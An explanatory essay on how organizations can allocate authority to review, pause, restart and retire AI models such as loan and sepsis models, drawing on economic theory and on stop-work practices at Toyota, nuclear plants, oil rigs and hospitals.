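At a hypothetical bank, a review costs $40,000, and a lapse costs $500,000 and happens 2% of the time. A bad loan model would lose $200,000 a year for another two and a half years unless a review removed it. Reviews are worthwhile if more than one in ten removes a bad model. For a minor model that would lose only $20,000 a year, with a lapse costing $50,000, more than four in five reviews would have to do so. If the bank had 300 models, reviewing them all for renewal every two years would cost $6 million a year. Reviewing only the 20 most consequential ones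 would cost $400,000 a year.

If the bank requires too many renewals, it could also pay for reviews that don't remove its bad models, because overloaded reviewers tend to approve what they can't assess.

Automatic expiry of a model's approval is riskier when the model protects people. In a related case, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme opposed automatic expiry for the markers on benefit files that identify vulnerable people. It wanted staff to contact the person before removing a marker. A hospital's sepsis alerts shouldn't stop because a committee missed a meeting. The hospital could send an overdue renewal to its chief medical officer, who would have 30 days to renew the approval for a short period or move staff to the fallback before the alerts stop.

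## Which ways of allocating authority work?

A bank can take months to decide whether to retire a loan model but may have only minutes to decide whether to pause one, so it can give the two decisions to different people. An organization can leave decisions about a model to the model owner, an independent control function or a committee. It can let any front-line worker stop the model. It can also have software stop the model automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, and leave the restart to a person. Nobody appears to have compared these five allocations directly on AI models, so the case for each rests on economic theory, individual incidents and other industries' experience with the right to stop work.

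### Where the knowledge is

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, call knowledge specific if it is hard to transfer from one person to another and general if it is easy. The number of loans a model approved today is general knowledge, since anyone can read it off a screen. A loan officer's sense that today's approvals look wrong is specific, because it rests on years of meeting borrowers. An organization can either move the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or move that right to whoever has the knowledge. Moving knowledge takes time, because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it, and for some decisions the opportunity is gone by then.

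Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody knows before a failure which fact will be crucial, though afterwards it often looks as if somebody could easily have passed it on. To be sure of passing it on, staff would have to report many other facts that nobody would ever need. A bank therefore can't solve the problem with longer reporting forms, and it has some reason to let the officer who notices the odd approvals act on them.

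Giving a decision right to someone lower in the hierarchy also has a drawback, because people's aims differ from the organization's. Jensen and Meckling imagine a right moving step by step away from the chief executive. As it approaches the people with the relevant knowledge, the organization loses less through poor information but more through conflicting aims. The best place for the right is where one more step down would lose as much through conflicting aims as it would gain through better information. That place may be near the top, since senior people have specific knowledge too. The chief financial officer, for example, knows how the company should finance itself, just as a machine operator knows a machine's quirks.

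The argument is harder to apply when the knowledge is split among several people, as it usually is when a bank considers retiring a model. An emergency pause requires much less knowledge, often only one person's good evidence that something is badly wrong.

### Who proposes and who approves

People with the right knowledge may still use their authority badly. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the results. The same people usually initiate and implement. If they don't bear most of the financial consequences, Fama and Jensen expect successful organizations to have someone else ratify and monitor. At a bank, the head of lending would propose and run the loan model, while the risk department would approve it and check its results. Adobe's AI committee, which doesn't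 report to the product team, follows the same principle.

Fama and Jensen make an exception for small organizations in which one or a few people hold all the relevant knowledge. It can be efficient for them to take all four steps, provided they own the business and so bear the losses from their own mistakes. Founders who lend their own money have good reason to stop a model that loses it. The exception is less convincing when the harm falls on outsiders, because the founders may lose nothing if the model unfairly rejects applicants.

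As with a launch, the model owner proposes a restart and benefits from it, so someone else should approve it. But a head of lending who switches off a profitable model seldom does so for personal gain, so the theory gives little reason to require a second signature for a pause. This is an inference from a theory about companies, partnerships and nonprofits, and neither paper tests it on decisions to stop a model.

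### The price of waiting

On a Friday evening, a bank suspects that a broken data feed is making its loan model approve everyone. If the fault is real, the model does $500,000 of harm an hour in loans that borrowers will never repay. A pause costs $20,000 an hour in lost business and overtime. If p is the probability that the fault is real, pausing pays when

p · $500,000 > $20,000,

which means when p exceeds 4%. The bank should therefore stop the model even for an alarm that is false nine times in ten.

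The head of lending may wait longer to pause the model, because the lost business will appear in this month's results, while the bad loans will default over the next two years and several people will share the blame. If p is the chance of a fault, a manager who bears the full cost of the pause but only a tenth of the harm compares p · $50,000 with $20,000, and so waits until p exceeds 40%. If the risk department instead bears all of the harm but only a tenth of the cost of the pause, it will stop the model whenever p exceeds 0.4%.

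Approvals can also be expensive. If a pause needs three approvals that take 20 minutes each, a real fault does $500,000 of harm in the hour before anyone may act. The approvers might prevent a needless pause, but switching the model off during their discussion would cost $20,000. Discussing first is cheaper only if p, the probability that the fault is real, is below 4%.

The example assumes that a pause does no harm beyond its $20,000 an hour. Some models prevent harm when they work, as a sepsis model is supposed to. If a working model prevents $250,000 of harm an hour, pausing it pays only when

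p · $500,000 > $20,000 + (1 − p) · $250,000,

which raises the threshold to 36%. Stopping may also have a fixed cost. If the bank needs two hours to find out whether the fault is real, and each stop adds $60,000 for clearing the backlog, the threshold in the original example becomes 10%.

The example also leaves out other complications. Nobody on duty will know p precisely. Harm seldom occurs at a steady rate, and some of it falls on people whose losses the bank doesn't count. A restriction may be better than either choice; for example, the bank could cap the size of new loans while it investigates. A series of false alarms will also change how people respond to the next alarm.

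### The five allocations compared

| Who decides | Information | Speed | Incentives | Typical failure | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | How the business uses the model and what a pause would disrupt | Minutes, if on duty | Bears most of the cost of a pause and less of the harm | Waits too long | Early pauses, and proposals to change, restart or retire the model |
| Independent control function | Test results and trends across many cases | Hours or days, unless it monitors the model live | Takes blame for failures but loses little from a pause | Hears too late, or is too cautious | Restrictions and approval of restarts |
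| Committee | The combined knowledge of several departments | Days or weeks | Members share the blame, so none may feel responsible | Delay, or one member blocks a decision | Retirement, and setting limits in advance |
| Any front-line worker | What is going wrong in front of them | Seconds or minutes | Gains little from a stop and may fear a superior | Silence, or too many false alarms | Emergency pauses for visible harm |
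| Automatic trigger, with a human restart | Only what the software measures | Seconds or less | Depend on whoever sets the limit | Misses faults it doesn't measure, or stops a sound model | Fast, measurable harm |

A model's owner should always be allowed to pause it, but someone else should have that right too, because the owner is the person most likely to wait too long.

A control function's independence is of little use in an emergency if its staff see only monthly reports. Europe's trading rules require monitoring in real time. A committee can't monitor in real time, but it can decide in advance what should trigger a pause and give a duty manager the right to order one.

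An automatic trigger could pause the loan model if it approves more than, say, 90% of applicants in an hour. That would catch the broken data feed, but not a fault that makes the model reject good borrowers and accept an equal number of bad ones, since the approval rate wouldn't change. A loan officer might notice that fault within a day.

The bank can combine these allocations. Software could stop the model when approvals jump. Any loan officer could raise an alarm that forces a stop unless a duty manager clears it within minutes, and the head of lending could order a pause at any time. The risk department would have to agree to a restart, and a committee would decide on retirement. This design is plausible, but nobody has tested it as a whole. There is more evidence on giving authority to front-line workers, because factories, oil companies and hospitals have used similar rights for decades.

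### Stop rights in factories, reactors and oil fields

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull an overhead cord or press a button when they notice a fault. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description of what normally happens next. A numbered lamp lights to call the supervisor, and the line stops when it reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job. The line keeps moving if the team leader can solve the problem before then, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). Workers therefore don't need permission, yet many of their alarms don't interrupt production. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing agents works in a similar way, though far more slowly.

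Workers may not pull the cord even when they have one. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, workers pulled it 2,000 times a week, according to the BBC report *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, they pulled it only twice a week because of generations of mistrust between workers and managers, according to a passage quoted in Lean Blog's *Exploring the BBC’s Take on Lean Production at Toyota and Ford* (2007).

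The contrast is famous but weak evidence. It comes from a journalist's comparison of two plants that made different vehicles, and the passage doesn't show how many faults Ford's workers saw. The Toyota figure is also uncertain. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*, a training company's blog, gives 5,000 pulls a day for Toyota's Kentucky operation, more than ten times as many.

Nuclear plants separate the authority to stop a reactor from the authority to restart it. An American industry standard from 1976, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed, gives reactor operators authority to shut the reactor down if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. Protective circuits also shut it down automatically when measurements cross set limits. A senior operator directs the return to power after such a shutdown. This combination is close to the one proposed for the bank. The standard is evidence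 of what the industry considers sensible, but it doesn't establish how often operators use their authority or whether another arrangement would do worse.

In oil and gas, the equivalent is called stop-work authority. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, a United Steelworkers guide (Sallman and Engler, 2022), defines it as workers' right to stop unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated the potential hazard and dealt with it. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that workers had used this authority in several cases, including one that involved a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency (openparliament.ca, 2011).

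Many front-line employees are too reluctant to stop a job, even when managers repeatedly tell them they may, according to JPT's *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a column in a petroleum engineers' magazine. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, lists reasons for this reluctance, including being new, feeling intimidated and hearing from colleagues that "this is how we've always done it". These are practitioners' impressions and don't show how common the problem is.

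Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, Lloyd's Register surveyed the safety culture on that rig and three others owned by Transocean. About 54% of the workers on Deepwater Horizon, and 43% across all four rigs, said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, according to Energy Voice, which cites the New York Times. Nearly 40% of those interviewed on the four rigs said that company officials typically investigated past problems strictly to attribute blame. The Society of Environmental Journalists describes the survey as confidential, which makes candid answers more likely. The figures on reprisals concern reporting a problem, which takes less courage than stopping a well. The survey doesn't show that fear kept anyone silent on the day of the explosion.

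### What gets people to use the right

Workers at one water utility stopped jobs so often that they hardly thought about it. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork there, during which a researcher accompanied six repair crews. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it back to the dispatchers with a note of what the job needed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

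Crews didn't have to justify stopping work. They knew that managers had listened to colleagues who stopped because of fatigue and hadn't punished them. Written procedures had much less effect. The researcher saw only one crew stop because of a checklist requirement, when its job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. Crews saw little point in stopping over requirements they considered impossible to meet, because the next crew would face the same conditions.

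It also mattered whether someone else could do the work. Crews felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water, and they carried on with urgent jobs if no replacement crew was free. A loan officer will find it easier to pause a model if underwriters are ready to take over. Havinga and colleagues studied only one organization, and many of the stops were about having the right tools or enough time. The results may therefore not extend to an engineer who wants to halt a profitable system against a superior's wishes.

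A surgical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore tested that harder case. In December 2001, it began to let nurses stop doctors who broke infection-control rules while inserting a catheter into a large vein, except in an emergency. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) reports that nurses intervened in 12 of the first month's 38 insertions. In the two weeks before, nurses had quietly observed doctors and seen violations in 10 of 26 insertions. If doctors were still breaking the rules as often, nurses would have seen violations in about 15 of the 38 insertions and intervened in most of those.

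The nurses had objected that it wasn't their job to police junior doctors, and the doctors had worried about their credibility. The unit's leaders met both groups and presented the rule as teamwork for the patients' safety. They also told nurses to page the senior physician if a junior doctor ignored an objection. Nurses said afterwards that they felt more comfortable intervening because others now expected them to.

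Catheter infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days in early 1998 to none in late 2002. In a comparison unit they fell from 5.7 to 1.6. The right to stop may have contributed little to the improvement, because nurses had it for only the last 13 of those 60 months and it was the last of five measures. The earlier four were staff training, a cart with all the supplies, a daily question about whether each catheter was still needed, and a checklist. Berenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures may have been more effective than others.

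A later program brought similar measures to intensive care units across Michigan and also encouraged staff to stop doctors, according to Relias Media's *Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections*. But when nurses at the participating hospitals considered whether a new nurse would challenge a senior physician who ignored the checklist, they almost always answered "there is no way the nurse would speak up", according to Pronovost's account in *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions.

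A superior's behavior can greatly affect whether subordinates challenge a mistaken instruction. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half that their opinion was important, and told the others to follow instructions and save their questions. The surgeon then wrongly instructed each student to cut tissue without first sealing it. Of the encouraged students, 82% questioned the instruction and didn't cut, compared with 30% of the others. This is good evidence that the surgeon's behavior caused the difference, although no patient's safety or student's job was at risk in the simulator.

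Training people to be assertive seems less effective. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, found no improvement from a workshop on speaking up. Havinga and colleagues report that some aviation courses made people more willing to challenge superiors during training, but that research has not found that such programs as a whole improve safety.

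Executives from Virginia Mason Medical Center, a Seattle hospital, visited Japan, and the hospital then copied Toyota's system. Employees could raise a Patient Safety Alert, but many were reluctant. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* explains that some feared doctors' anger or their colleagues' disapproval, and others had reported problems before and seen nothing happen. In 2003 a pharmacist read a doctor's handwritten "25" as "75", and the patient, who was already very ill, died soon after receiving the drug. The order also contained an abbreviation that the hospitals' accrediting body had called potentially dangerous. The clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped the order for that reason, but none did.

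Executives answered the alerts themselves instead of sending supervisors. In one case, a doctor ordered a nurse to start chemotherapy before the patient had had two required tests. She called the chief of cancer services, who supported her. When the doctor then shouted at her on the phone, the chief raised an alert about the doctor, and the hospital removed the doctor from duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person, and the story spread through the hospital. The Virginia Mason Institute teaches the hospital's methods to others, so it has an interest in presenting them favorably. Its account is more useful as a description of what managers can do than as a measure of how much harm the alerts prevented.

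### Many may stop, few may restart

These practices suggest letting many people stop an AI model but only a few restart it. Anyone who notices a fault can then stop the model before being able to explain what went wrong, and the model stays off until someone who has the explanation restarts it.

False alarms are the most obvious cost of letting many employees pause a model. Suppose each of 200 loan officers can pause it, and each does so needlessly once every two years. If each pause lasts half an hour and costs $20,000 an hour, the 100 needless pauses a year cost $1 million. Suppose also that catching a real fault an hour sooner prevents $500,000 of harm but adds an hour's pause, for a net saving of $480,000. The rule then saves money only if it catches faults an hour sooner more than about twice a year.

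Toyota's version would be much cheaper. Suppose an officer's alarm gives a duty manager two minutes to look before the model stops, and the manager clears nine out of ten false alarms. The needless pauses then cost $100,000 a year, and catching one real fault every four years is enough to justify them. This assumes that the manager never clears a real fault by mistake, but a manager who has cleared 90 false alarms may not look closely at the next one. Knight Capital's staff generally ignored the kind of automatic e-mail that warned of its faulty router.

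Virginia Mason's executives worried about this too, and one recalled the fear "that we would never get the line started again". They first limited alerts to significant events, but staff and executives delayed repairs by arguing over what was significant. In February 2005 the hospital began to accept every safety concern and sort them by severity. About 1% of concerns were in the most serious category and 8% in the next. A bank could similarly let officers report anything but start the two-minute countdown only for signs of a severe problem, such as the model approving an applicant with no income.

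Sabotage is a less familiar risk, and there is little evidence on how often people misuse the right to stop a model. An angry employee could pause a model on the busiest day of the year. A criminal could bribe someone to pause a bank's fraud detection, or flood the bank with fake applications to set off an automatic stop. The bank can reduce the damage by recording who ordered each stop, requiring a second person's approval if the same employee orders another within a day, and making sure that the stop button can't do anything else. What happens after the stop matters most. If payments wait for human review while fraud detection is off, the criminal gains little. If they go through unchecked, a single employee should be able to pause the model only for his or her own cases.

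Limiting who may restart a model can also keep it switched off for too long. If the only person who may restart it is away from six on Friday evening until six on Monday morning, a pause lasting that whole time costs $1.2 million. That person may also have reason never to approve a restart, because nobody will blame him or her for a failure of a model that is switched off. A deadline helps with both problems. For example, that person or a deputy could be required, within a day, to restart the model, move the work to a fallback or record why the pause should continue.

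Stop-work policies can be vague about restarts. *Stop Work Authority (SWA)*, a policy of the Washington State utility Snohomish PUD, requires that work not resume until all concerns "have been adequately addressed", but that sentence doesn't specify who decides whether they have been. For an AI model, the natural choice to make that decision is a control function that has seen the explanation of the fault and the results of running the repaired model in silent mode. The person who stopped the model should be able to comment, since they may know whether the repair fixes the original problem. They should not have a veto, because one employee could then keep the model off indefinitely.

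### Six tests of real authority

An examiner or auditor can check six things to find out whether people can really stop a model, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Test | What to check | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Named holders and deputies | Whether someone with the right answers an unannounced call on a Friday evening | Reasoning, and incidents in which nobody knew who should act |
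| Working access | Whether that person can stop a test copy of the model without help | Reasoning only |
| Timed drills | How many minutes pass between a planted alarm and the stop | Reasoning only |
| Record of stops | Who stopped the model, why, for how long and what happened next | Weak evidence from car plants; counts from one hospital unit |
| Protection for people who stop in good faith | What later happened to them, and what colleagues say in confidence | A randomized trial in a simulator, fieldwork at one utility, and a hospital's own account |
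| Review of refused requests | What the model did after each refusal | Reasoning, and a similar practice at one hospital |

Naming a deputy is easy and useful. If the person with authority over the model answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, adding an equally reliable deputy raises the chance of reaching at least one of them in that time to 99%, provided that they don't miss calls for the same reason, such as attending the same conference.

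Drills help an organization estimate what a delay in stopping a model would cost. If a failure costs $500,000 an hour, a bank that needs 40 minutes to stop its loan model in a drill should expect to lose more than $330,000 in a real failure. The bank should also keep the drill's data out of its live systems, which Knight Capital failed to do in 2011.

A record with no stops is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The auditor can resolve some of the ambiguity by taking the faults that were discovered later and checking how many of them staff had stopped, and how quickly.

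Protection from retribution has the strongest evidence behind it, but that evidence is more about what managers do than what they promise. Written promises are common. Snohomish PUD bans retribution against people who stop work, and in 2013 VA's *Stop the Line for Patient Safety Initiative* promised similar protection to employees of American veterans' hospitals who reported risks. Such promises may help a little. Havinga and colleagues cite earlier focus groups in which workers valued having a policy to refer to when they stopped a job. They also note that some policies turn the right to stop into a duty, which lets the employer blame workers who didn't. The auditor should therefore check the later pay and promotions of people who stopped a model, including those who turned out to be wrong, and commission a confidential survey like the one on the Transocean rigs.

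Few organizations seem to review refused requests, but Virginia Mason did something similar. An executive who thought an event didn't merit an alert couldn't dismiss it alone. The disagreement went to the senior vice president for quality and, if she was uncertain, to the chief executive. Refusals are also easier to evaluate than stops, because the model keeps running after a refusal and the bank can see what it did. After a stop, the bank may never learn whether the model would have failed. In the example where pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 4%, a manager should refuse only requests that fall below that threshold. If two of 20 refused requests turn out to have concerned real faults, the manager may have been unlucky, but if four do, he or she is almost certainly refusing too many.
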